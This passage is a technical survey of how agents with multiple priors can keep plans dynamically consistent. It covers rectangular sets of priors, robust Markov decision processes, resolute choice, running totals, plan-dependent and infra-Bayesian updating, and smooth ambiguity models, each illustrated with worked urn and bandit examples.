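The formula takes the probability of each piece of news from one prior, P0, and the beliefs that follow each piece from a possibly different prior. When these priors are all the same, the formula returns that prior, so the hull contains all of C.

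The agent can now value a plan h backwards from the last date:

V_t(h) = min over m in M_t of E_m[u(h_t) + β V_{t+1}(h)]

Here M_t is the one-step-ahead set at the current node, h_t is the payoff there, u is the utility function and β is the discount factor. At the last date, the value is the utility of the final payoff.

### Five axioms and a theorem

Epstein and Schneider derive this recursion from five axioms about the agent's preferences at each node:

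- Conditional preference: the ranking of plans depends only on what the agent knows at the node and on what the plans yield from there on. This is consequentialism.
- Multiple priors: the ranking at each node satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms, with payoff streams that are the same in every state taking the place of sure payoffs.
- Risk preference: the agent makes the same trade-offs between lotteries at neighbouring dates, whatever the date and the state. This leads to a constant discount factor.
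- Dynamic consistency: if two plans have the same payoffs up to now, and one will be at least as good as the other in every state at the next date, it is at least as good now. It is strictly better now if it will be strictly better throughout some event that the agent takes seriously.
- Full support: the agent takes every event in the tree seriously.

The theorem states that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when the agent maximises discounted expected utility under the worst prior in a closed, convex and rectangular set, and updates each prior in the set separately. Each prior must give every event in the tree a positive probability. The set and the discount factor are unique.

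The recursion produces consistent plans because raising a plan's value at any of the next nodes can't lower its value now. So if one plan is at least as good as another at all of the next nodes, it is at least as good now.

The proof of the converse starts from dynamic consistency, under which the current value of a plan depends on its future only through its values at the next nodes. Epstein and Schneider show that this dependence must take the maxmin form, with a minimum over one-step-ahead beliefs. Each of the later values is also a minimum over priors. Combining these minima gives a minimum over every recombination of the agent's beliefs, so the original set and the recombined set represent the same preferences. Only one closed, convex set can represent a given maxmin preference, so the two sets must be equal and the original was already rectangular.

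The theorem concerns the agent's whole ranking of plans. In *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern distinguish consistency of that ranking from time consistency, which concerns only the optimal decision. Under the maxmin rule, a rectangular set of priors guarantees both if every observation is possible, but in general neither implies the other. An agent whose set is not rectangular may therefore still keep to its best plan in a particular problem.

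### The urn after the repair

In the urn example, both bets also win if G is right. The agent plans to bet on B, but after learning "not G" it switches to tossing a coin to choose between the bets.

The original set has one unknown, the probability b of B, which lies between 1/6 and 1/2. It determines the probabilities at both steps of the tree. The probability of G is g = 2/3 − b, which runs from 1/6 to 1/2. After "not G", the probability of R is ρ = (1/3)/(1/3 + b), which runs from 2/5 to 2/3. Both g and ρ fall as b rises, so a low g always comes with a low ρ.

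The hull breaks this link and allows every pair of g and ρ within the two ranges. The probabilities of R, B and G become (1 − g)ρ, (1 − g)(1 − ρ) and g, and the plans have these values:

- The bet on R is worth g + (1 − g)ρ. This is lowest at g = 1/6 and ρ = 2/5, where it equals 1/2.
- The bet on B is worth g + (1 − g)(1 − ρ). This is lowest at g = 1/6 and ρ = 2/3, where it equals 1/6 + 5/18, or 4/9.
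- The coin after "not G" is worth g + (1 − g)/2, which is 7/12 at g = 1/6.

| Plan | Guarantee under the original priors | Guarantee under the hull |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on R | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Bet on B | 2/3 | 4/9 |
| Coin after "not G" | 7/12 | 7/12 |

Only the bet on B changes in value, because its worst case in the hull is a combination outside the original set. In an urn of 90 balls, that combination is 50 red, 25 blue and 15 green, although the agent knows that exactly 30 are red. Across the hull, the number of red balls ranges from 18 to 50.

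The agent is now consistent, because it plans from the start to flip the coin and keeps to this plan. Judged by the original priors, it gives up 1/12, the difference between 2/3 and 7/12. The hull doesn't change the agent's beliefs after "not G", so the agent acts as it would have without the repair and recovers none of the guarantee that it used to lose by changing its mind.

The value of 7/12 also depends on when the coin lands. In Epstein and Schneider's model, a randomised choice is a lottery that forms part of the payoff, so nature can't react to its result. If the agent sees how the coin landed before it places the bet, the result becomes a node of the tree, and the hull lets nature choose ρ again at that node. The worst case is then 2/5 for the bet on R and 1/3 for the bet on B. This makes the coin worth 1/6 + 5/6 × 11/30, or 17/36, which is less than the 1/2 from betting on R. An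 agent that uses the hull will therefore want the coin only if it draws its action and takes it in a single step.

### Two starting states after the repair

In Grand-Clément's example with an unknown number u, the agent is equally likely to start in s0 or s1. Its best plan is to take a1 in s0 and flip a coin to choose its action in s1. This plan guarantees 1/4 because u is the same in both states.

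In the event tree, the agent first learns its starting state. Under all the original priors, u is independent of the starting state, but the hull also contains priors under which u is 1 when the agent starts in s0 and 0 when it starts in s1, so nature can in effect choose u separately for each starting state.

Playing a1 in s0 then has a worst case of 0, and tossing the coin in s1 has a worst case of −1/2. The plan that guaranteed 1/4 is now worth −1/4, while playing a1 in both states is worth 0. The agent therefore plans to play a1 in both states, and its guarantee under the original priors falls from 1/4 to 0.

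The repair removes a coin flip from the plan in this example and added one in the urn example, but it lowers the agent's guaranteed value in both. *The Price of Relearning* (2026) gives the general rule that moving to the hull can never raise a plan's guaranteed value, because the minimum is taken over a larger set. Every plan keeps its guaranteed value only if the original set was already rectangular.

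### Rectangular sets in robust Markov decision processes

Research on robust Markov decision processes uses "rectangular" in a related sense. Iyengar's *Robust dynamic programming* brought the idea into that field, drawing on Epstein and Schneider's work, among others. There, the set contains possible parameters of the environment, such as rewards or transition probabilities, and it is rectangular if the parameters of each state can vary independently of those of other states. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses a stricter version in which the parameters can also vary independently for each action.

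The two senses coincide in the example with two starting states, because the agent acts once and learns only the state. They differ when the agent returns to a state. In an event tree, each return is a new node with its own one-step-ahead beliefs, whereas in the basic robust model, nature chooses a state's parameters once and they apply on every visit.

In the two-action example, whether randomising helps depends on the version of rectangularity. The example has only one state, so the set of r1 and r2 is automatically rectangular by state, and the fair coin still guarantees 1/2 per episode. If nature can also choose the reward of each action separately, it can set both to 0, so every policy guarantees 0 and the coin doesn't help. Whether the agent's priors are rectangular on an event tree is a separate question that depends on what the agent learns and when.

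Researchers who study robust decision processes impose rectangularity mainly to make computation easier, as *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) explains. Rectangularity lets them solve for the worst case one state at a time. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) reports a 2024 result that independence by state, or by state and action, is essentially the only structure that allows this in general.

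The assumption often fails, because one hidden factor can affect many states, as u does in the example. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) mentions a compromise in which nature chooses the hidden factors independently, so the states remain linked through those factors.

An agent that is uncertain only about its rewards needs the rectangularity assumption less because, as Grand-Clément points out, the linear program over state-action frequencies finds its best policy without it. However, there may be no single policy that is optimal from every starting state. In the example, treating the states as independent would provide such a policy, but the agent would lose its entire guarantee of 1/4.

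### Many episodes

The recursion gives different advice about repeated coin flips depending on whether the reward hypothesis can change and whether the agent learns it. Consider 100 episodes of the two-action example, without discounting. The agent draws each action and takes it in one step, and it remembers what it did. It considers every prior over r1 and r2. (Strictly, full support excludes priors that are certain of one hypothesis, so the values below are limits for sets that come ever closer to including them.)

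Suppose first that nature redraws the hypothesis in each episode and the agent then learns it. At every node, the one-step-ahead set allows any probability q of r1. If V_n is the best value with n episodes left, and x is the probability of playing a1, then

V_n = max over x of min over q of [qx + (1 − q)(1 − x)] + V_{n−1} = 1/2 + V_{n−1}

so V_100 is 50, and the agent reaches it by flipping a fair coin in every episode. Strict alternation is worth 0 and a single initial flip 1/2, as they are against any nature that sees past actions but not the current flip.

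This case resembles Epstein and Schneider's "ambiguous random walk", which moves up or down by 1 at each step, with a probability of moving up between (1 − κ)/2 and (1 + κ)/2, where κ measures the ambiguity. If q had the same range and κ were 0.2, alternation would guarantee 40 over 100 episodes and per-episode flips would guarantee 50. Epstein and Schneider see no problem with dynamic consistency here, because someone who describes the process one step at a time has already specified a rectangular set.

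In the second case, the hypothesis is fixed and the agent learns it from its first reward. The agent is uncertain only at the first node, so there is nothing to recombine and the hull adds no priors. The recursion therefore gives the same values as the original maxmin rule: 99.5 for flipping a coin once and then following the evidence, and 50 for alternation.

Epstein and Schneider's model has a tree that is fixed in advance. This causes no difficulty here because both actions reveal the hypothesis. But the theorem would not directly cover a case where a2 earned 1/2 under both r1 and r2, because the agent would then learn the hypothesis only by playing a1, so its choice would determine which tree it was in.

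### Rewards that the agent never sees

The third case is a fixed hypothesis that the agent never learns. Epstein and Schneider do not discuss hidden rewards, so the following is an inference from their definitions. Their theorem assumes that the agent knows each payoff when it receives it, and an unseen reward violates this assumption.

Applying the recursion anyway, by taking the worst case of each unseen reward as it arrives, would be a mistake. It would give alternation a value of 0, as if the hypothesis could change with each reward, although alternation is certain to earn exactly 50.

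The solution is to count all the rewards at the end. We add a final date at which the hypothesis is revealed, set the payoffs at all earlier dates to zero, and make the final payoff the total reward for the whole series. Every payoff is now known when it is received, so the theorem applies. Nobody has to reveal the hypothesis to the agent, because the final date is only an accounting device.

With this accounting, the recursion reproduces the running totals that made the agent follow its timetable. But the agent's past draws are also nodes of the tree, and they come before the hypothesis is revealed, so the hull lets nature choose the hypothesis after seeing them. A single initial flip is then worth 0, because nature picks the hypothesis under which the agent's repeated action earns nothing. Flipping in every episode is worth the expected value of the lower total, about 46.0. The table compares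 the three cases.

| Reward hypothesis, T = 100 | Single initial flip | Per-episode flips | Strict alternation | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawn and revealed in each episode | 1/2 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Fixed and revealed by the first reward | 50 | 50 | 50 | 99.5 |
| Fixed and never revealed, counted at the end | 0 | 46.0 | 50 | 50 |

Under the original maxmin rule, all three schemes tied at 50 when the hypothesis was fixed and hidden, but the recursive agent strictly prefers the timetable. When the number of episodes is even, it has a reason to avoid coin flips, because the imbalance they leave in the totals lowers their value when evaluated over the hull.

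The same accounting works if the agent learns its rewards late, provided that they count on the date when it learns them.

### The cost of the hull

Epstein and Schneider's own doubts about the urn concern bets that the next piece of news leaves unsettled. The difficulty is more general, because whether a set is rectangular depends on the order in which information arrives. If the agent with the urn first learned whether R is right, the original set would already be rectangular, since R has a known probability of 1/3 and the only ambiguity is about what follows "not R". A commitment to bet on B would then be worth 2/3, the same as with no news. If the news is about G instead, the commitment is worth only 4/9, even though the bet pays in the same cases and the agent has committed itself not to respond to the news.

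If an agent can decide whether to receive the news about G, it matters when it uses the hull. If it uses the hull only when the news is coming, it values receiving the news at 7/12 and remaining ignorant at 2/3, so it will give up as much as 1/12 to remain ignorant, as a sophisticated agent without the hull does. If it uses the hull in either case, both options are worth 7/12 and it gives up nothing to avoid the news. But then it undervalues the bet on B even when no news is coming and it would have no incentive to change its plan.

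The extra priors can also make the agent more pessimistic about the unknown quantity itself. Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, gives the example of a decision-maker who must infer a policy's effect in one population from a study of another. The effect in the study population is −2 or 2, with equal odds, and the effect in the target population is within 1 of it. The decision-maker believes that the average effect in the target population is zero, so approving the policy is worth 0 in advance.

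Suppose the decision-maker will see a signal that identifies the study effect correctly with probability p. If they take the worst case separately after each result and then average, the value of approval is 1 − 2p. This is still 0 for an uninformative signal (p = 1/2), but −1 for a perfect one. The value falls as the signal becomes more accurate, even before the signal is seen, because the worst-case beliefs after each result no longer combine to give an average effect of zero.

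Lim concludes that people should evaluate decisions separately after each result only if this adds no new beliefs about the unknown quantity. This test is useful, but it does not rule out every harmful hull. In the example with two starting states, the original set already contains every distribution of u, so the hull adds no beliefs about u itself. It adds only beliefs about how u depends on the starting state, but these are enough to remove the guarantee.

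### Defences of the hull

Epstein and Schneider distinguish between the probability laws that a person considers possible and the priors that represent the person's preferences. Only the set of priors includes the effects of reasoning, such as planning backwards. On this view, the extra priors in the hull express how the agent plans, given that it will reconsider after the news, and the agent need not believe that the urn might hold 50 red balls. This answers the objection that the agent has forgotten what it knows, although the loss of 1/12 remains.

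Ceron and Vergopoulos (2020), in *Recursive objective and subjective multiple priors*, turn the distinction into a formal defence. Their decision-maker has two rankings. The first contains only the comparisons that the evidence settles, because one plan is at least as good as another under every prior that the evidence allows. The second ranking guides actual choices and has to compare all plans. Two main axioms connect them:

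- Consistency: the choices follow the evidence when the uncertainty about the plans will be resolved at the next date. Such plans offer no opportunity to hedge between later preferences.
- Caution: the decision-maker prefers a plan that will be free of ambiguity after the next piece of news, unless the evidence strictly favours the ambiguous plan after at least one possible piece of news.

Together with some standard conditions, these axioms imply that the person applies maxmin to the rectangular hull of the evidence. Ceron and Vergopoulos allow any evidence and build the rectangular set from it, in reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who object to a theory of updating that works only for convenient information structures.

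They also explain why the agent should not shrink its set of priors to a rectangular one instead. In the urn, every value of b gives a different g and a different ρ, so a rectangular subset can contain only one value of b. Shrinking the set would therefore leave a single prior and remove the agent's aversion to ambiguity.

Their main example shows how strong a requirement Caution is. An urn holds 100 balls, with as many red as yellow and as many blue as pink. A bet on "blue or yellow" wins with probability 1/2. The person will first learn whether the ball is in the red and blue group or the yellow and pink group. After either answer, the chance of winning could be anything from 0 to 1. The hull omits the link between the two groups, so its worst case gives the bet a value of 0 even before the person learns the group. The person would therefore prefer a sure payment of 0.01 to an exactly even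 chance of 1.

A bet on a fair coin has the same structure if the agent will learn only whether the coin matches the right reward hypothesis. This information led to the reversal that Elga and Gustafsson described. The hull removes the reversal, but it does so by assigning zero value to a bet on a coin that the agent knows is fair. Ceron and Vergopoulos accept that critics may question their axioms, and see their result as moving the debate to whether the axioms are reasonable.

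Bastianello and colleagues defend the hull as a rule for a panel of experts, such as climate scientists advising a government. Each prior is one expert's opinion. The government follows the panel when it is unanimous and otherwise applies maxmin. To avoid later regret, the government adds imaginary experts who combine one member's probabilities for the coming news with other members' opinions about what would follow.

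The enlarged panel must keep all the original experts. It must not change the range of probabilities for each possible piece of news or the range of opinions after each piece. The hull is the largest panel that meets these conditions. Following a single expert would also ensure consistency, but Bastianello and colleagues see no objective way to choose the best one.

Their second example is harder to defend. Suppose 30 of 90 balls are red and the others are blue or green in any proportion. A bet on red has a known 1/3 probability of winning, and a bet on "blue or green" has a known 2/3. If the panel will learn whether the ball is green, the guarantee under the hull is 1/9 for the first bet and 0 for the second. The government therefore prefers the bet on red, even though it is known to be half as likely to win.

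Bastianello and colleagues accept this reversal because they think it reflects the ambiguity that the news will create. They also quote Ghirardato and colleagues, who find dynamic consistency compelling only for comparisons that ambiguity does not affect. But the reversal is a serious drawback for an agent that adopted maxmin to secure a guarantee, because the original guarantee of 2/3 held under every prior that the evidence allowed, and the agent could have had it by ignoring the news.

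### Kuhn's theorem under ambiguity

By Kuhn's theorem, a player can produce the same outcomes by randomising once over complete plans or by randomising at each move. With a single prior, the best plan in advance therefore also gives the best choices later. *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (Aryal and Stauber, 2014) shows that for maxmin players the two kinds of strategy still produce the same outcomes, but a strategy that is optimal in advance may no longer be optimal when the player comes to move.

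In their example, player 1 chooses L, R or O. O ends the game and gives player 2 a payoff of −1. After L or R, player 2 chooses M or N without knowing which player 1 chose, and receives the following payoffs.

| Player 2's choice | After L | After R |
|---|---|---|
| M | 0 | 101 |
| N | 101 | 100 |

Player 2 believes that player 1 chooses R with probability at least 1 − ε and knows nothing more about L and O. Before play begins, the worst case is that all the remaining probability goes to O. M is then the best choice, because it earns slightly more than N after R. But when player 2 comes to move, O is no longer possible, and the worst case is that the remaining probability goes to L. If ε is greater than 1/102, player 2 now prefers to play M with probability only 1/102, which earns about 100.01 after either L or R.

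The hull repairs this example. For ε = 0.1, M guarantees 90.8 under the original beliefs and the mixture guarantees 89.9. Under the hull, M's guarantee falls to 81.7 while the mixture's stays at 89.9, so player 2 plans the mixture from the start. As with the urn, the repair adds randomisation to the plan and lowers its guarantee under the original beliefs, here by 0.9.

This repair does not work in all games. Aryal and Stauber add a third player, who can't tell whether player 1 chose O or the other two played R and N. Their example requires players 2 and 3 to hold the same beliefs about player 1, and player 3 to treat the other two players' choices as independent. If player 3 is also uncertain about player 2, a set of beliefs that is rectangular for player 2's information produces a set that is not rectangular for player 3's information. For some payoffs, player 3 will then abandon its plan.

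Aryal and Stauber conclude that an analyst who wants consistent plans must either let the players hold different beliefs or study only games in which the conflict does not arise. Otherwise, the analyst must assume that each player foresees its own later choices and plans around them.

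## Other ways to keep a plan consistent

The rectangular hull makes an agent consistent by adding priors, but this lowers the agent's guarantee in both the urn example and the example with two starting states. Other repairs keep the same set of priors and change how the agent chooses, remembers, updates or weighs its hypotheses. The two examples test these repairs against different temptations. In the urn example, the agent plans to bet on B but is tempted to flip a coin after learning "not G". In the example with two starting states, the agent's plan includes a coin flip, which it is tempted to drop when it finds itself in s1.

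### Commitment and resolute choice

The most direct fix is to carry out the plan regardless. An agent that can hand its plan to a machine has no later choice to make. The philosopher Edward McClennen argued in 1990 that an agent can do this without a machine. A resolute agent follows a plan because it adopted the plan, even if it would choose differently starting afresh. Both kinds of agent bet on B after "not G", and both flip the coin in s1 and obey it, so they keep the guarantees of 2/3 and 1/4.

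A resolute agent gives up consequentialism and needs a reason to follow its plan when another choice has a better worst case, as the coin does after "not G". Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, give a reason for cases where nature picked the prior before the news arrived. They prove that the advance plan is then an equilibrium strategy and remains the right strategy after the news. Averaging over nature's equilibrium strategy gives a single prior under which the plan is also optimal. For the urn, this prior can have any b from 1/3 to 1/2, because B is then at least as probable as R. With two starting states, the average value of u must be 1/2. In s1, a1, a2 and the coin then all earn 0 on average, so the agent loses nothing on average by flipping.

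A resolute agent may have to ignore what it learns. In an example from Grünwald and Halpern, restated here for the two-action case, r1 has a known probability of 2/3, and the agent sees a signal whose relation to the reward function is completely unknown. The best plan is to play a1 whatever the signal shows, which guarantees an expected reward of 2/3. After either signal, updating prior by prior leaves the probability of r1 anywhere from 0 to 1, so the agent would flip a fair coin and expect only 1/2. The agent knows this in advance. In other problems, such as the Monty Hall problem, the best plan uses the information but differs from what the agent would do after conditioning on any broader event.

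People seem more inclined to give up the plan. Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, used a three-colour urn and asked subjects to choose both before and after a signal. Most ambiguity-averse subjects violated dynamic consistency, consequentialism or both, and they were more likely to satisfy consequentialism than dynamic consistency.

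An agent that can neither bind itself to a plan nor trust itself to follow one can still use consistent planning, the sophisticated agent's strategy, which Siniscalchi analyses in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (2011). Consistent planning doesn't change the priors, but it recovers none of the lost guarantee in either example.

### Running totals

An agent that acts over many episodes can often keep to its plan by tracking a running total for each hypothesis. In the two-action example, it plays the action that serves the hypothesis with the lower total so far, or a1 if the totals are equal. Suppose an agent chooses its first four actions by coin flip and then follows this rule for the remaining six.

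| Episode | Reason for the choice | Action | Total under r1 | Total under r2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coin | a1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Coin | a1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | Coin | a2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | Coin | a1 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | r2 is behind | a2 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | r2 is behind | a2 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | Tie | a1 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | r2 is behind | a2 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | Tie | a1 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | r2 is behind | a2 | 5 | 5 |

The series ends in an even split without more coin flips. If the agent had kept flipping after episode 4, its expected totals would have been 6 and 4, so counting raises the guarantee from 4 to 5. When the number of episodes is odd, a fair coin flip in the last episode makes the expected totals equal. If one hypothesis is too far behind to catch up in the remaining episodes, the agent serves that hypothesis in all of them.

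The rule also produces uneven splits. If a2 earns 3 under r2, the agent plays a1, a2, a1, a1, which brings both totals to 3, and then repeats. It plays a1 three-quarters of the time, which is the maxmin share, without calculating that share. The method that Fudenberg and Maskin take from Sorin for discounted rewards is similar, but uses shares of the total weight instead of rewards.

Always choosing the best action for the hypothesis with the lower total so far can be a mistake when there is a good compromise. If a third action earned 0.9 per episode under both r1 and r2, an agent following this rule would still alternate between a1 and a2 and earn 50 over 100 episodes under either hypothesis, while the third action would earn 90. In such cases, the agent should apply maxmin to the final totals of whole plans.

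The agent has to remember only the difference between the totals if there are two hypotheses, or K − 1 differences if there are K. It doesn't need to see its rewards, because it can calculate them from its own actions and the candidate reward functions. In tasks with states, it also needs to know which states it visited.

Running totals do not help an agent that acts only once. In the urn example it still switches to the coin, and in s1 it still abandons the coin. But if the example with two starting states is repeated with the same u, keeping a running total restores most of the guarantee. Suppose the agent has earned 1 − u on each of k visits to s0 and has played a2 on j visits to s1. Its total is k(1 − u) + j(2u − 1), which is k − j when u = 0 and j when u = 1. The lower of these is largest when j is half of k, so the agent should play a2 in s1 about once for every two visits to s0. Over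 100 episodes, with about 50 visits to each state, this guarantees about 25, or 1/4 per episode, with almost no need for a coin.

### Updating rules that depend on the plan

A third repair changes how the agent updates. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, keep the maxmin rule but apply Bayes' rule only to some of the priors. Which priors are updated depends on the plan the agent chose and the plans that were available. Their consistency condition concerns only the chosen plan. After learning E, the agent must not prefer another available plan to the chosen one if the two differ only when E is true.

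To construct such a rule, the agent finds the priors under which continuing with the plan is best. It picks one of them and keeps only priors under which continuing is worth at least as much as under the one it picked. The most cautious version keeps as many priors as possible. In the urn example, continuing with B is best when b is at least 1/3, so after "not G" the agent keeps every b from 1/3 to 1/2. The probability of B then runs from 1/2 to 3/5. The bet on B guarantees 1/2, as much as the coin, so the agent can carry out its plan.

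In the variant where both bets earn 0 under G, the agent plans to bet on R. After the same news it keeps every b from 1/6 to 1/3 instead. Hanany and Klibanoff rule out the simpler approach of keeping only b = 1/3 in both versions, which would make R and B equally likely. They add a third option that pays 19/36 if the ball is red or blue and the same as the bets if it is green. This option changes neither advance plan. But after "not G", the agent will bet on a colour only if it gives that colour a probability of at least 19/36, and no single set of beliefs can do this for both R and B.

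In the example with two starting states, the rule makes the coin optimal only by leaving the agent indifferent between a1, a2 and the coin. Continuing with the coin is best only when the average value of u is 1/2, so the most cautious rule keeps the priors with an average of at least 1/2. Under these priors, all three options have a worst case of 0. No other set of beliefs does better, because the agent would prefer a1 if it thought the average might be below 1/2, and a2 if it were sure the average was above 1/2.

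The plan with the coin was strictly better than the alternatives in advance, at 1/4 against 0, but afterwards it is only as good as they are. This illustrates one of Hanany and Klibanoff's impossibility results, that no updating rule that keeps the maxmin form can always preserve strict preferences for the chosen plan. They also prove that no such rule can always preserve the ranking of all the available plans.

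Epstein and Schneider find a similar form of consistency in robust control, an approach that Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought from engineering into economics. The decision-maker has a reference model and considers every model within a certain KL divergence of it. The worst of these models for the chosen plan distorts the reference model where the plan is most vulnerable. After each piece of news, the distortion allowed is limited to the amount this worst-case model had assigned to that branch when the plan was made. The decision-maker then carries out the original plan, but may rank other plans differently than before.

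Epstein and Schneider object that behaviour then depends on branches that did not happen. They describe two consumers who have the same wealth and face the same prices in every future they still consider possible, but whose prices would have differed in an event that did not occur. Under robust control, they can still choose different spending plans, because nature had divided its budget differently. Hanany and Klibanoff accept such dependence but prove that the condition Epstein and Schneider identify is too strong for maxmin agents in general, because it also covers comparisons with plans that were never available.

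The later paper *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* extends plan-dependent updating beyond maxmin to several other models, including minimax regret with a set of priors. Knox (2003), in *Foundations for Learning How to Invest when Returns are Uncertain*, also gives up consequentialism. Knox requires an investor's overall preferences to agree with those they would have if they knew the unknown parameter, such as the true distribution of returns. They need not agree with preferences that depend only on the latest news. This permits a wider class of sets of priors than rectangularity does.

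### Infra-Bayesian updating

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed an updating rule that records what the agent stood to gain in the branches that did not happen. The rule is part of infra-Bayesianism, which nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* page describes as a theory of reinforcement learning for cases where the truth may lie outside the agent's class of models.

An ordinary update removes the outcomes that did not happen and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Rescaling each prior separately loses information that a maxmin agent needs. The infra-Bayesian update instead turns each prior into a pair (m, c). The first part, m, is what remains of the prior after the agent removes the outcomes ruled out by the news, without rescaling. The second part, c, is the expected reward that the prior assigned to the removed outcomes. The agent values a choice f at

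min over (m, c) of [sum over remaining outcomes s of m(s) × f(s) + c]

In the urn example, a prior with parameter b leaves weights of 1/3 on R and b on B after "not G". Both bets would have earned 1 under G, which had probability 2/3 − b, so c = 2/3 − b. The three choices then have these values:

- The bet on B is worth b + (2/3 − b), which is 2/3 for every b.
- The bet on R is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − b), or 1 − b, which is 1/2 in the worst case.
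- The coin is worth ½(1/3 + b) + (2/3 − b), or 5/6 − b/2, which is 7/12 in the worst case.

These are the values the agent calculated in advance, so it bets on B. The full rule then subtracts a constant and rescales all the values by the same factor, which doesn't change their ranking. Here that gives 0.6 for B, 0.5 for the coin and 0.4 for R.

In s1, c is the ½(1 − u) that the agent expected from s0. Adding it to half of the reward in s1 gives the coin a value of 1/4 for every u. Since a1 and a2 each have a worst case of 0, the agent strictly prefers to flip the coin. The table compares worst cases under the three ways of updating, and its infra-Bayesian values are before rescaling.

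| Updating rule | Urn after "not G": R, B, coin | Starting state s1: a1, a2, coin |
|---|---|---|
| Prior by prior | 2/5, 1/3, 1/2 | 0, −1, −1/2 |
| Plan-dependent, most cautious version | 2/5, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Infra-Bayesian | 1/2, 2/3, 7/12 | 0, 0, 1/4 |

The rule also makes the agent follow the result of a coin flip after seeing it. If a single initial flip selects a1 for 100 episodes, c includes half the reward that 100 episodes of a2 would have earned. Following the flip is then worth 50 under both hypotheses, which is the calculation Machina's reply requires.

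In exchange, the agent gives up consequentialism, and its beliefs can no longer be separated from its goals. To calculate c, it has to know its utility function and what it would have done in the other branches. If it wrongly recorded that it would have earned nothing under G, it would value R at 1/3, the coin at 1/4 and B at 1/6. It would then bet on R, which would lower its guarantee, calculated in advance, from 2/3 to 1/2. If nobody foresaw an observation, the agent may have no clear answer to what it would have earned otherwise.

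Consistency matters in this framework because the framework is also a theory of learning. A regret bound measures how well a policy does from the agent's initial point of view, so it guarantees nothing if the agent later abandons the policy. The update also lets the agent assign ordinary probabilities to several hypotheses that are themselves ambiguous. Each hypothesis then counts in proportion to how much is at stake under it after the agent's observation. A hypothesis under which every action has the same value doesn't affect the decision, so an agent that gives some weight to disaster being inevitable can still act sensibly in case it isn't.

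### Smooth ambiguity models

The smooth ambiguity model, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed in 2005, replaces the minimum with a weighted average. The agent gives each hypothesis i a weight π_i and values a plan at

V(f) = sum over i of π_i × φ(E_i[f])

where E_i[f] is the expected utility of f under hypothesis i and φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, the agent is a Bayesian. If φ curves downwards, the agent dislikes differences between hypotheses. With equal weights on r1 and r2 and the square root for φ, a1 alone is worth 0.5 and the fair coin is worth √0.5, or 0.71. The agent therefore still has a reason to randomise. Because φ applies to expected totals, a single initial flip, per-episode flips and alternation are all worth √50 over 100 episodes.

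Smoothing out the minimum doesn't by itself make the agent consistent. *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2022) gives an example with an urn in which one-third of the balls are red and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Every proportion has equal weight, a winning bet pays 100, and φ(x) = ln(1 + x). A ball is drawn, and the agent learns whether it is yellow before betting on "blue or yellow" or "red or yellow". If it isn't yellow, the agent can update the probabilities within each hypothesis and either leave the weights on the hypotheses unchanged, as in the paper's calculation, or update them too by Bayes' rule. The table adds this second method and the option of choosing between the bets with a fair coin.

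| Choice | Before the news | After "not yellow", same weights | After "not yellow", updated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue or yellow | 4.21 | 3.69 | 3.84 |
| Red or yellow | 4.17 | 3.98 | 3.89 |
| Fair coin between them | 4.20 | 3.93 | 3.93 |

With unchanged weights, the agent switches from blue to red. With updated weights it switches to the coin, as the maxmin agent does.

Savochkin and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, a smooth agent with a strictly curved φ can be both consistent and consequentialist in only three cases. In the first, there is no ambiguity about which news will arrive. In the second, there is no ambiguity about what follows the news. In the third, φ is exponential, φ(z) = c − k × e^(−γz) with positive k and γ, and the agent's beliefs meet a condition that plays the same role as rectangularity.

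The exponential works because it turns sums into products. Under each hypothesis, the expected reward z is the sum of what the agent expects from each possible piece of news, so e^(−γz) is a product with one factor for each piece. If these factors are independent across hypotheses, the average of the product is the product of the averages, and the agent can find the best choice after each piece of news separately. If hypotheses also disagree about how likely the news is, this works only if the ranking of later choices doesn't depend on that likelihood.

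The example with two starting states fails this test because the same u determines the rewards in both states. Suppose u is 0 or 1 with equal weight. Any smooth agent with a strictly curved φ plans to flip the coin in s1 but prefers a1 once it gets there, even if φ is exponential. Making u independent across the two states would restore consistency by removing the coin from the plan, as the rectangular hull does.

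Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji also proposed a recursive version, in which the agent applies φ separately at each stage. That version is always consistent, but Savochkin and colleagues show that it agrees with the original formula only in the same three cases. In *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (2026), Marinacci, Principi and Stanca extend the restriction to a much larger class of models. They assume that the agent plans recursively and always prefers a plan that gives more discounted utility in every state. They prove that the agent's attitude to ambiguity then can't change when all its outcomes improve by the same amount. This excludes a φ such as ln(1 + x), which makes the agent less averse to ambiguity as its rewards grow.

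If such an agent also likes to hedge, it must have variational preferences. It values a plan by taking the minimum, over priors, of expected utility plus a penalty for implausible priors. Maxmin is the special case where each prior's penalty is either zero or infinite. Consistency then requires the plan's value in advance to equal its value calculated one step at a time, a condition Marinacci and colleagues call generalised rectangularity. The agent can therefore soften the worst case, but it still faces the trade-off between a consistent recursion and its original hedge.

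### A single prior

The oldest way to keep a plan consistent is to choose one prior and update it by Bayes' rule. The agent is then both consistent and consequentialist, whatever it learns and in whatever order. With b = 0.4, it bets on B both before and after learning "not G", and it has no reason to toss the coin.

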